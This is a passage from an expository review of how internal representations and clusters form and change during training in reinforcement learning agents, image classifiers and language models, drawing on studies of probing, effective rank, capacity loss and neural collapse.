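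An agent may encode information about a concept before it can use it. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) tested AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on the board game Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The tests included both probes and positions in which AlphaZero had to use a concept to win. Its play on these positions improved about halfway through training. One concept was the "bridge", a pair of stones that the opponent can't separate with a single move. Some information related to the bridge seems to have been present before AlphaZero could use it, which happened only about 60% of the way through training.

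### When chess concepts appear

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, separated changes in the network from changes in the data by testing every checkpoint on positions from the same collection of human games. AlphaZero's training games changed as it improved, but the correct labels for a probe can stay the same throughout training, because a fact such as whether a player has both bishops depends only on the position.

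They probed the network's 20 main layers for many concepts, from simple facts about pawns to the overall score that the chess program Stockfish 8 gives a position. For concepts with a numerical value, they measured success with $r^2$, which is 1 for a probe that predicts perfectly and 0 for one that always predicts the average. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers assigned to the positions.

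Many concepts began to become readable around 32,000 steps into AlphaZero's million steps of training. Its choice of opening moves also changed quickly at about this time. At first, a probe could barely predict the Stockfish score, but by 64,000 steps it could do so from the tenth layer with an $r^2$ above 0.75. Its accuracy levelled off at about 128,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results, so the timing was not specific to one set of starting weights.

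AlphaZero and the Sokoban agent both acquired most of the concepts early in training. AlphaZero's test positions stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain the rise. But AlphaZero learned from its own games, which changed during training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network trained on a fixed set of games would acquire the concepts in the same order or at the same pace.

Information can also become harder to read as training continues. The $r^2$ for a measure of material imbalance (roughly, which side has the more valuable combination of pieces) fell in the later layers after about 100,000 steps. In the well-trained network, threats were easier to read from an early layer than from a late one. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and then discards it, or encodes it in a form that a linear probe can't read. They warn that researchers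 who look only at the last layer, for instance with t-SNE, may miss it.

The basis of the network's value estimates also changed during training. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict these estimates from the human concepts and found that early in training the estimates depended mainly on material. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only later. Two positions with equal material but very different king safety would therefore have similar values early on and different values later. If the network groups positions by value, we would expect it to separate these two positions as training continues, though McGrath and colleagues did not test this.

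### A readable concept is not yet a cluster

These probe results don't show when clusters form, because a probe can detect a fact even if the frames that share it don't cluster. The early rise in probe scores shows when certain information became available, but clusters could have formed before that or not at all.

The probes in the Sokoban study also read one square at a time. If the numbers for all the squares labelled "up" did form a cluster, it would group squares, and a single board could have squares in all five clusters. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues' clusters in Ninja group whole game frames.

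McGrath and colleagues found something closer to a semantic cluster in the finished chess network. They looked at the positions where their probe's prediction of the Stockfish score was furthest off. The prediction was too favourable to White in 12 of these, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. On a t-SNE map of the tenth layer, the badly predicted positions were bunched together. This suggests that the network represents such positions similarly, but the researchers drew the map only for the end of training, so it doesn't show when the bunching began.

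In *Clustering-Based Weight Orthogonalization for Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots and plotted representations from the policy network at five stages. In the early stages, particularly the second and third, the points were spread unevenly. Later they tended to separate into two regions of similar size.

The clusters that seem to form during reinforcement learning here may be partly due to a special layer in the network. This layer divides its recent inputs into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that always returns as many groups as the user requests, so the pictures would show two colours whatever the data looked like. Ma and colleagues themselves say that the layer makes the representations cluster. There are no matching pictures of an agent with an ordinary layer, so it isn't clear how much of the separation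 would have happened anyway.

### Why the representation keeps moving

Ma and colleagues added the layer to stop robots from forgetting. A robot has to learn to stand before it can learn to walk. They argue that training on walking can damage what the network has learned about standing, and the mathematics of a single layer shows how.

Suppose the layer's input is $s_1$ when the robot is standing and $s_2$ when it is walking. A training step on the walking state changes the layer's output for the standing state by

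$$-\alpha\, g\,(s_2 \cdot s_1)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient at the layer's output. The change depends on the overlap between the two inputs, $s_2 \cdot s_1$. If $s_1$ is (1, 0) and $s_2$ is (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.6, and each step changes the output for standing by 60% as much as the output for walking. Ma and colleagues' layer removes the shared part of the update, leaving (0, 0.8). The output for standing then stays the same, while the output for walking changes by 64% of the usual amount.

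The agent's representations of two states in the same tight cluster overlap almost completely, so training on one state changes the output for the other by nearly as much. This helps when both states require the same response, but it also means that new experience can alter the agent's behaviour in states it no longer visits.

As the policy changes, the agent reaches new states and its training targets change. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a frame of Ninja that is 100 steps from the mushroom is worth about 0.7 points if the agent goes on to reach the mushroom 20% of the time. If a later version of the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the same frame is worth about 3.3 points, and the network has to learn the new value even though the picture is the same.

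DQN's targets also depend on the network's own value estimates, so the targets would change with those estimates even if the agent's data stayed the same.

### What effective rank measures

Researchers have studied the effects of these moving targets mainly by measuring how many dimensions a representation uses. A layer may output 512 numbers, but if many of them always rise and fall together, the representations vary in far fewer than 512 independent ways.

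Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a measure called effective rank. They stack the representations of many states into a table $\Phi$ and compute its singular values, $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_d$. These measure how far the representations extend along each of $d$ perpendicular directions, from the most important to the least. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the total:

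$$\mathrm{srank}_{\delta}(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i} \geq 1 - \delta\right\}, \qquad \delta = 0.01$$

A later study of PPO, *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024), squares the singular values before adding them up, so small ones count for less. The table shows both measures for four frames with four features each.

| Arrangement of the four frames | Representations | Singular values | Rank, plain sum | Rank, squared |
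|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | (3, 0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 0), (0, 0, 0, 3) | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Two identical pairs | (3, 0, 0, 0) twice, (0, 3, 0, 0) twice | 4.2, 4.2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Evenly spaced on a line | (3, 0, 0, 0), (6, 0, 0, 0), (9, 0, 0, 0), (12, 0, 0, 0) | 16.4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two loose pairs, far apart | (10, 1, 0, 0), (10, −1, 0, 0), (−10, 0, 1, 0), (−10, 0, −1, 0) | 20, 1.4, 1.4, 0 | 3 | 1 |

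Effective rank doesn't measure clustering. The second and fourth arrangements both have two clear clusters, but their ranks differ. The third has the lowest rank and no clusters. If an agent's rank falls during training, its clusters may be tightening, merging, or spreading into a smooth line. The last row also shows that ranks from different studies are comparable only if the researchers used the same formula.

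### Falling rank, even with fixed data

Kumar and colleagues measured effective rank in agents that learn values, including DQN, and found that it fell after an initial period of learning. When agents learned from a fixed set of recorded Atari experience, the rank often ended between 20 and 100, although the representation had 512 features. Performance generally worsened as the rank fell.

The agents in these Atari experiments never collected new data, so the falling rank can't have come from a change in the states they visited. The rank still fell when they trained on four times as much recorded data, which covered much more of the game. In experiments where agents did collect their own data, the rank fell sooner if the network took more training steps for each step of play.

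Kumar and colleagues then looked for the cause with a series of controlled experiments:

- They restarted the network from new random weights each time the targets changed. The rank still fell, so the cause wasn't damage that had built up in the weights over training.
- They kept the policy fixed and trained the network only to estimate that policy's values. The rank still fell.
- They replaced the targets with the complete rewards of finished episodes. The rank no longer collapsed.

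The last result suggests that the drop in rank comes from bootstrapping, the use of the network's own estimates as training targets. In a small grid world where the correct values could be calculated, a network trained directly on those values kept a much higher rank.

In these experiments, the agent's representations changed substantially without any exploration, and the change depended on how the agent computed its targets. Exploration may well cause other changes, but a researcher who sees representations shift in an ordinary DQN agent can't assume that new experience is responsible.

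A lower rank doesn't necessarily destroy useful clusters, either. Zhang and colleagues' module fits eight well-separated clusters in two dimensions, so a representation with 20 active directions has plenty of room for them. A lower rank may instead remove finer distinctions that the agent needs to estimate values accurately. In the grid world, Kumar and colleagues found that as the rank fell, the features fit the correct values steadily worse, even with the best possible output weights.

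### Capacity loss and collapse in PPO

A network can also become worse at learning new things. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced a measure of this, which Moalla and colleagues applied to PPO. The researcher takes a checkpoint and trains it for a fixed number of steps to imitate a randomly initialised network on a fixed set of states. The error that remains is the capacity loss. If this error is larger for later checkpoints, the agent's training has made its network harder to retrain. Because every checkpoint gets the same states and task, changes in which states the agent visits can't affect the comparison.

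Earlier work had found falling rank and rising capacity loss in agents that learn values. Moalla and colleagues looked for both in the policy networks of PPO agents, with five training runs for each setting. The policy's rank eventually declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight set-ups with simulated robots (four robots, each with two types of network). Capacity loss grew during training in both the policy and value networks, and the policy's rose sharply around the time its rank collapsed.

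Moalla and colleagues then increased the number of passes PPO makes over each batch of experience, and found that the policy's rank fell sooner. Performance also collapsed in three of the six Atari games and with three of the four robots. They report that fewer passes only delay the collapse, which still comes if training continues long enough. An agent trained for a shorter time might therefore never show it.

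In the collapsed networks, most units in the last hidden layer were dead, meaning that they output zero for every state the agent met. If all of them are dead, the representation of every state is a list of zeros, and the scores for the actions are

$$W\phi(s) + b = W \cdot 0 + b = b$$

where $W$ contains the output weights and $b$ is a list of constants. The agent then has the same action probabilities in every state, and every semantic cluster has merged into a single point. Dead units also pass no error signal back to earlier layers, which makes it hard for further training to revive them.

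PPO limits how much each policy update can change the probabilities of actions, but this limit doesn't apply to the representation, which can still deteriorate. Moalla and colleagues found that the limit also worked less well once the representation had deteriorated, so each problem made the other worse. When they added a loss that restrained changes in the last hidden layer, performance held up better. This suggests that changes in the representation contribute to the collapse and don't merely accompany it.

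Their rank measurements come from whatever states the agent was visiting at the time, so part of a decline in rank could reflect a narrower range of states. This could account for some of the milder declines, but it is unlikely to explain the complete collapses, since dead units are a fault of the network.

### Moving, changing members or disappearing

An agent's clusters can change during training in three different ways. A cluster can move to another part of the feature space while keeping the same members. It can exchange members with other clusters. Or it can disappear, because its frames spread out or all the clusters merge. In this invented example, frames A and B show the ninja before a gap, and C and D show it beside the mushroom.

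| Frame | Earlier checkpoint | Clusters move | Members change | Clusters disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (gap) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| B (gap) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (6, 0) | (3, 0) |
| C (mushroom) | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |
| D (mushroom) | (6, 1) | (−1, 6) | (6, 1) | (3, 0) |

At the earlier checkpoint, a probe can identify the mushroom by checking whether the first number is greater than 3. After the clusters move, this probe misses both mushroom frames, although the distances between frames have not changed. A new probe that checks the second number works perfectly.

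When the members change, A joins C and B joins D, so the clusters no longer match the game situation at all. A newly trained probe still works perfectly, because the second number is 0 for both gap frames and 1 for both mushroom frames. Retraining probes at every checkpoint, as the Sokoban and chess studies did, can therefore show only that the information is still readable, not whether clusters have moved or exchanged members.

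The strongest evidence is that clusters disappear. Moalla and colleagues' collapsed agents represented all states in nearly the same way, so any earlier clusters must have disappeared. Their agents' representations also seem to have shifted during training, since the inputs to the last hidden layer's units grew in every game and robot task. If every number in the representations doubled, the distances between states would double too, and the clusters would keep their members. But the researchers didn't check which states stayed together, so some clusters may have exchanged members.

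To test whether clusters change members between two checkpoints, a researcher can run the same frames through both, cluster each set of representations, and count the pairs of frames that the two clusterings treat alike, either by grouping them together or by separating them. Suppose there are six frames in two clusters of three, and one frame moves to the other cluster. It leaves two frames and joins three, so five of the 15 pairs change and the agreement is 67%. The researcher must also correct for chance, because two unrelated clusterings into eight equal groups would agree on about 78% of pairs in a large set of frames.

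Halvagal and colleagues' maze experiment comes closest to such a test. They found broad similarity early in training that later narrowed to the groups that suited each agent's objective, so some states that had been close together must have moved apart. But they measured the average similarity of pairs and did not assign states to clusters, so the result doesn't show how many states changed groups, or whether the groups stayed the same once the agent had learned the maze.

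## Are the clusters in image and language models really fixed?

Zhang and colleagues ran experiments only on games, so they rely on earlier work by others when they call clusters in "some" image and language tasks "static". In those tasks, a cluster contains individual images or words. For language, they cite GloVe and an explanation of word2vec. Both methods, from 2014 and 2013 respectively, produce a word embedding, which is a table with one row of numbers per word. Words with related meanings have similar rows.

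"Static" describes a table of word vectors fairly well. The training text doesn't change while the table is being learned. "Bank" has only one row, so it has the same position in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. People who use the table normally download the finished version, so they don't see the numbers change during training.

But once training stops, an agent's encoder also gives the same frame the same representation every time, and the descriptions of the eight Ninja clusters come from a trained agent. A fair comparison requires studying image and language models during training.

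### How words become neighbours

word2vec starts from random numbers, so related words are no closer than unrelated ones. In one common version, every word has a list $v$ for when it is the word in focus and another list $u$ for when it is a neighbour. Whenever two words occur near each other in the text, a training step moves the first word's list by

$$\Delta v = \alpha\,\big(1 - \sigma(u \cdot v)\big)\,u$$

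where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This has the same form as the rule for how reward moves an agent's representation, an error multiplied by a direction. Here the direction is the neighbour's list, so two words that keep the same company move the same way.

Suppose "doctor" starts at (0.2, 0) and "nurse" at (−0.2, 0), and both often occur near "hospital", whose neighbour list is (0, 1). The cosine similarity of "doctor" and "nurse" is −1 at first. Each time either word occurs near "hospital", its second number grows. When the two words have reached (0.2, 2) and (−0.2, 2), their similarity is 0.98, even if they have never shared a sentence. (Training also pushes apart randomly chosen pairs of words, which keeps the whole vocabulary from ending up in one place.)

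The text determines which words appear in similar contexts, but the clusters form only as training adjusts the lists of numbers that represent those words. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) makes the related claim that the way language models arrange concepts in hierarchies comes from which words occur together.

### Broad groups before narrow ones

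In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out exactly how groups develop in a very simple network. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict the item's properties, such as being able to fly. It has one hidden layer and only multiplies its input by two tables of weights, one after the other. A single table could compute the same predictions, but learning with two is more complicated because the update to each depends on the other.

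Their analysis breaks the data down into distinctions, such as animal versus plant or canary versus salmon. Each distinction has a strength $s$, which is larger if it accounts for more of the properties. (Mathematically, the strengths are the singular values of the table of correlations between items and properties.) If the weights start small and random, the network's knowledge of a distinction grows as

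$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

Here $a_0$ is the tiny starting value and $\tau$ sets the unit of time. The curve stays nearly flat, rises steeply and then levels off at $s$. The time this takes is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the starting value and also how close to $s$ the curve has to come. Apart from the logarithm, the time is inversely proportional to the strength.

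For example, a canary and a salmon might share 15 properties that plants lack, an oak and a rose might share 15 that animals lack, and each species might have two properties of its own. The animal–plant distinction would then be four times as strong as the distinction between the two animals or between the two plants. With strengths of 4 and 1 and all starting values at 0.01, the formula gives a time of about 1.5 for the broad distinction and 4.6 for the narrow ones.

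Saxe and colleagues also give a formula for the hidden layer, in which an item's position along each distinction is proportional to $\sqrt{a(t)}$. For the four items, the two formulas give the following values.

| Time (in units of $\tau$) | Animal–plant distinction learned | Canary–salmon distinction learned | Distance, canary to salmon | Distance, canary to oak | Silhouette of the animal and plant clusters |
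|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1 | 88% | 7% | 0.37 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 100% | 36% | 0.84 | 2.09 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 100% | 80% | 1.27 | 2.19 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 1.39 | 2.23 | 0.38 |

All four items start out equally far apart. By time 1, the animals and plants form two tight clusters, and the network represents a canary and a salmon almost identically. The clusters then loosen as the species separate within them, and the silhouette score falls by half. This happens even though the network is trained on the same four items and properties throughout.

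These waves depend on the hidden layer. A network with a single table of weights has learned about 63% of every distinction at time 1, whatever the distinction's strength. A network with a hidden layer can also make temporary mistakes that the data never supported. Saxe and colleagues show that such a network predicts more strongly that a salmon can fly as it learns what animals have in common, then less strongly as it learns to separate fish from birds.

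The theory leaves out a lot, and it assumes that the inputs are nearly uncorrelated, whereas the pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. But in an earlier simulation that Saxe and colleagues reproduce, a nonlinear network learned the distinctions in the same order: animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species.

### What happens after an image classifier stops making mistakes

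The best-documented case of clusters forming on fixed data is neural collapse. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three network designs on seven standard image datasets, for 300 or 350 passes through the data. They tried many learning rates, which brought the total to 480 models. At intervals during training, they ran the training images through each network and recorded the representations in the last layer before the output. Every checkpoint of a given network received the same images, so any change in its clusters had to come from the network.

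As training went on, the last layer approached a very simple arrangement with four properties:

- The representations of all images in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
- The class means end up equally far from their common centre and as far apart from one another as possible.
- The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's answer becomes simply the class whose mean is nearest.

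The first property amounts to a tightening of clusters, which Papyan and colleagues measure by

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes how representations vary within classes, and $\Sigma_B$ describes how the class means vary around the overall mean. The dagger denotes a pseudo-inverse, which acts as a kind of division. With only one feature, the expression is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them and by the number of classes.

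Suppose two photographs of dogs have feature values of 1 and 3, and two of cats have 7 and 9. The variance within each class is 1 and the variance between the classes is 9, so the measure is 1/18, or about 0.056. If the dogs later move to 1.9 and 2.1 and the cats to 7.9 and 8.1, the measure falls to about 0.00056. The clusters are much tighter, but the number of mistakes is still zero, because a cut-off at 5 separates dogs from cats perfectly in both cases.

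Papyan and colleagues found this pattern in all their networks. The measure kept falling well after the training error had effectively reached zero, which they defined as 99.9% accuracy on the training images (99.6% for ImageNet, the largest collection). Training still changes the network at that stage because the loss depends on the network's confidence as well as its answer. A correct answer with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, and raising the probability to 0.99 cuts this to 0.010.

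*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that the characteristics of the collapse develop gradually and appear before the network reaches zero training error. An image classifier's clusters therefore form during training and keep tightening until training ends, though which images belong to each cluster is mostly settled by the time the network classifies every training image correctly.

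It's less clear how much we can learn about meaning from these tight clusters, because the labels already group the training images, and a network that fits every label necessarily reproduces that grouping. New images are a better test. Between reaching zero training error and the end of training, accuracy on test images rose in 18 of Papyan and colleagues' 21 combinations of network and data, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. One network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, rose from 88.72% to 89.44%, but another's on ImageNet fell from 65.04% to 62.38%.

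*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which more collapse on the training images coincided with worse performance on test images or on a new task. So the clusters can keep tightening after they stop becoming more useful.

The second property also has an odd consequence for semantic clusters. With $C$ classes at the greatest possible distance from one another, the cosine similarity between any two class means, measured from their centre, is

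$$-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

For ten classes this is −0.11 for every pair. CIFAR-10 includes cats, dogs and lorries, and in a fully collapsed network a cat would be exactly as far from a dog as from a lorry. In Saxe and colleagues' network, the animals are still close together at the end of training because they share most of the properties the network has to predict. In a classifier's labels, by contrast, every class is equally different from the others. As with the agents that learned the maze by different methods, what the network has to output largely determines which inputs end up near one another.

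The name "neural collapse" can be confusing because researchers use "collapse" for different things. In the collapsed PPO agents, all states merged into one point. Neural collapse produces one point per class, which is what a classifier needs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes neural collapse from model collapse, in which generative models deteriorate when they train on the output of earlier models.

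### Why an agent's clusters may be less distinct

Game-playing agents may well have blurrier clusters than image classifiers. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe a version of their agent that has a stop-gradient between the module and the encoder and doesn't give the policy the cluster number. States in the same cluster still had similar meanings, but the boundaries between clusters were less clear. This result is better evidence that reinforcement learning organises states by meaning than the results with the full module, because here the module could not have created that organisation. It also suggests that the sharp boundaries in the full version come largely from the module.

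A simple explanation is that the training targets differ. An image classifier has a fixed number of possible labels, and all photographs of dogs have the same one. An agent's value targets change gradually as it approaches a reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, frames that are 10, 11 and 12 steps from a mushroom worth 10 points have values of about 9.04, 8.95 and 8.86. These values provide no boundary between clusters, so we might expect a value learner to arrange the frames along a line.

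If this is right, it reverses part of the usual view. Ordinary training strongly pushes image classifiers towards separate clusters, while an agent's training may only put similar situations near one another.

### Do language models collapse too?

A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), so one can treat it as a classifier with one class for every token in its vocabulary. Each class contains every passage in the training text that comes just before its token. If the model collapsed fully, every passage followed by "dog" would have the same representation.

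Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, looked for this pattern in 230 small language models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. They trained the models on TinyStories, a collection of about two million simple children's stories written by larger language models. The stories contain 29,233 different tokens.

Language violates all the usual conditions for neural collapse. It has too many classes for them all to be equally far apart. In n dimensions, at most n + 1 points can be, so the largest representation in the study, with 1,024 dimensions, had room for only 1,025. The classes are also very unequal in size, and language models normally make only a few passes through their text, far fewer than they would need to predict every token correctly.

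Perfect prediction is impossible because the same words can continue in different ways. More than half the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in about three-quarters of those cases. Since the words are identical, the model has to give them the same representation whatever comes next. That representation belongs to the comma's class and the classes of the other continuations, so these classes can't all shrink to separate points. Even an ideal model would be wrong about a quarter of the time after these words, with an average loss of at least 0.56.

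In spite of all this, Wu and Papyan found part of the pattern. The following table compares their results with those for image classifiers.

| Property | Image classifiers | Small language models |
|---|---|---|
| Representations converge to their class mean | Yes, and they continue after zero error | Variation shrinks with wider models and more training but doesn't vanish |
| Class means equally far apart | Nearly | Impossible for so many classes, but they spread out more evenly |
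| Output weights line up with class means | Yes | No consistent trend with model size |
| The nearest class mean gives the model's answer | Nearly always | More often with larger or longer-trained models |

As the models grew, the average similarity between class means fell to about 0.001, but similarity varied more from one pair of tokens to another. Wu and Papyan suggest that the remaining overlap is concentrated in certain pairs. In an image classifier, full collapse would place cats as far from dogs as from lorries, even though cats and dogs are more alike. A language model has too little room to keep all its tokens equally far apart, so it may retain more information about which words are alike.

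Wu and Papyan also looked at 15 words with several meanings. Passages about rivers and passages about money can both lead up to "bank", so averaging their positions should give a point near the centre of the whole vocabulary. For all of the words except "date" and "match", the mean was closer to the centre than the average token's was. The means for "well" and "wave" were about half as far out as the average token's. Unlike a word embedding, the model can give different uses of such a word different positions.

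To test whether collapse is related to performance among models of the same size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one small model on the same text in different random orders. Copies whose answers more often matched the nearest class mean also predicted new text better ($R^2 = 0.49$). Cluster tightness was much more weakly related to performance ($R^2 = 0.19$), and that relation could easily be due to chance, since it only just passed the usual significance test and tightness was one of seven measures. Still, the small differences between copies show that the outcome of training depends on the order of the data as well as its content.

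### The changing shape of a language model's representations

Wu and Papyan's models are tiny by current standards, and examining larger models this way takes a lot of computation. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) applied a measure that needs less computation to models with up to 12 billion parameters. They ran the same kind of text through many checkpoints and calculated how many dimensions the last layer's representations effectively used.

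Their version of effective rank starts from the share of the variance along each perpendicular direction, $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_d$:

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

If four directions have equal shares of the variance, the result is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2.

The loss fell steadily during training, but the number of dimensions rose and fell. Li and colleagues describe three phases. At first the representations quickly collapsed onto a few directions, and the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context. The number of dimensions then grew two- to threefold, while the models became better at reproducing short sequences of words from their training text. Finally, variance became more concentrated in the leading directions again, and the models improved at answering factual questions. In one model with 7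 billion parameters, further expansion and contraction followed.

This means a language model's arrangement doesn't form early and then stay fixed. But, as with agents, a change in rank doesn't show what happened to the clusters.

Li and colleagues' small mathematical model is more relevant to this question. It has a linear encoder, fewer features than classes, and some classes that are much more common than others. The common classes separate first, the representations expand, and then the rare classes form their own clusters. When the researchers made all classes equally common, or gave the encoder enough features for every class, the representations no longer contracted at the end. The order in which the classes separate resembles Saxe and colleagues' result, with frequency playing a similar role to the number of shared properties. It remains to be shown whether rare words form clusters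 late in the training of a full-sized language model.

In another test, they removed the ten directions with the most variance from the last layer of a model with a billion parameters. Its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions hardly changed, going from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 0.225, about what guessing among four answers would give. The most visible structure in the representations was therefore not what mattered most for answering these questions, which is a reason to be cautious about pictures of clusters.

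The representations also change after pretraining, the first stage of training, when developers train a model to follow instructions. Li and colleagues followed a model with 8 billion parameters through three such later stages. The number of dimensions rose when the model learned from example answers and when it learned from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, but fell when it learned by reinforcement, with rewards for answers that a program could check.

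In the reinforcement stage, the model learned from answers it had produced itself, so its data changed as it learned. The objective changed at the same time, so the changing data may not have caused the contraction. Training on fixed data also altered the representations a good deal in the two earlier stages.

### Change without training

A language model can represent the same word differently in different prompts, even though its weights stay the same. When the model processes "bank", each layer combines information from that word with information from the words before it. Its representation of "bank" can therefore differ between "she rowed to the bank" and "she borrowed from the bank". A word2vec table stores one vector per word, so "bank" has the same vector in both sentences.

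Whole groupings can also shift, as they did when Halvagal and colleagues described their maze to a language model in different prompt formats. The four senses don't cover this kind of dynamism. Language models can show it after training ends, but Zhang and colleagues' agents can't, because their encoder sees only one frame at a time.

### Where the contrast holds

Clusters in image and language models form during training and can keep changing as it continues. In classifiers, the same groups mostly become tighter. In Saxe and colleagues' network, broad groups divide into narrower ones. For large language models, the evidence concerns the number of dimensions in the representations, so we know that the representations keep changing but not how many inputs change clusters.

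Persistence is harder to compare because a photograph, unlike text, isn't a sequence. The last-layer clusters that Wu and Papyan studied in language models depend on the next token, so a model should move to a different cluster at almost every step. After "Once" it is in the cluster for "upon", and after "upon" it is in the cluster for "a". Clusters based on the topic of a passage could last much longer, perhaps in earlier layers, but none of these studies measured that.

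The real difference is that an agent's policy determines which frames it sees, and so how strong each distinction in its data is. A language model may train on new text at every step of its pretraining, but what it has learned so far doesn't affect which text comes next.

Saxe and colleagues' theory suggests why this could matter. In noisy data, their network learns a category only if the category's coherence is above 1:

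$$\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{SNR}\,\frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

Here $K_o$ and $K_f$ are the numbers of items and features in the category, $N_o$ and $N_f$ are the totals in the data, and SNR measures how reliably the features go with the category. Suppose an agent's data contains 1,000 frames and 1,600 features. Frames with a mushroom share 40 of the features, with an SNR of 1. If the agent reaches the mushroom in 30 frames, the coherence is 0.95 and no mushroom cluster forms. If a better policy raises the number of frames to 40, the coherence is 1.26 and the cluster can form.

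The theory assumes fixed data and a linear network, so the numbers only illustrate how exploration could determine which clusters an agent acquires and when. This could happen even if the clusters form by the same process as in a network trained on a fixed collection of images or text.

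## What happens when control is learned from fixed data, or a language model by reinforcement?

Unlike an image classifier, an agent trained from scratch learns from rewards instead of correct answers, receives its inputs in sequences, and gets different data as its policy changes. If its clusters also differ from the classifier's, any of these differences could be the reason.

Two other kinds of training help to separate these factors. In imitation learning, a network learns a sequential control task from recorded data that doesn't change. When developers train a language model by reinforcement, there is a reward and the data changes during training, but the network has already formed most of its representations.

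### Copying an expert

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It trains a network to predict the action an expert took in each recorded state. The network receives no reward and does not explore, and its mistakes never affect the data it trains on.

Qi, Yin and Yang (2024), in *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, asked whether networks trained this way develop clusters like those of neural collapse. Their first example is like a car on a straight road that has to stop at a given point as quickly as possible. The state consists of the car's position $q$, which is negative before the stopping point, and its speed $v$. The best policy always uses either full throttle or full brake. A car approaching the point should use full throttle as long as

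$$q < -\tfrac{1}{2}v^2$$

and full brake after that, in units where the greatest acceleration is 1. For example, a car that starts at rest 8 units before the point should accelerate for 4 units, reaching a speed of about 2.8, and brake for the other 4.

Qi and colleagues collected 5,000 examples each of throttle, brake and doing nothing, and trained a small network to predict the action. Doing nothing is right only once the car has stopped at the point, so those 5,000 examples are copies of one state. The representations in the second-to-last layer formed three clusters, one per action, at nearly equal distances from one another.

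These clusters group states by the correct action, not simply by how similar the inputs are. At a speed of 2.8, a car 4.0 units from the point should accelerate and one 3.9 units away should brake, so two almost identical states belong in different clusters. The car at rest 8 units away belongs in the same cluster as the car 4.0 units away. Such clustering is still to be expected, because the network is an ordinary classifier whose classes are actions.

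Their next test used images. In Lunar Lander, the player guides a spacecraft to a landing place by firing one of three engines or none. Qi and colleagues trained a PPO agent on the game's numerical state, recorded 500 demonstrations from it, and trained a separate image network to predict its actions from four consecutive frames. They measured how tightly the image network's representations clustered by action, using the ratio

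$$\mathrm{CDNV}_{c,c'} = \frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\|\mu_c - \mu_{c'}\|^2}$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance within class $c$ and $\mu_c$ is the class mean. If two classes each have a variance of 1 and their means are 4 units apart, the ratio is about 0.06. They also measured how unequal the class means were in their distances from the centre and in the angles between them. All three measures fell during training and approached zero.

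Clusters related to action can therefore form in a network that has never explored. The PPO agent that produced the demonstrations had explored, but the image network received only a fixed set of its frames and actions. The image network also had no clustering loss, unlike the imitation agent that Agarwal and colleagues trained on a jumping game. PPO agents also grouped states by action in Halvagal and colleagues' maze, so such grouping doesn't seem to require either reward or data that changes during training.

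### When there are no labels to copy

Labels account for the clusters in Lunar Lander, but many control tasks have no such labels. Qi and colleagues also studied a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. One person provided 500 demonstrations, which gave 55,480 training samples. An encoder network turned the images into a representation, and a decoder network turned the representation into a series of movements. The movements vary continuously, so the researchers had to decide which classes to look for.

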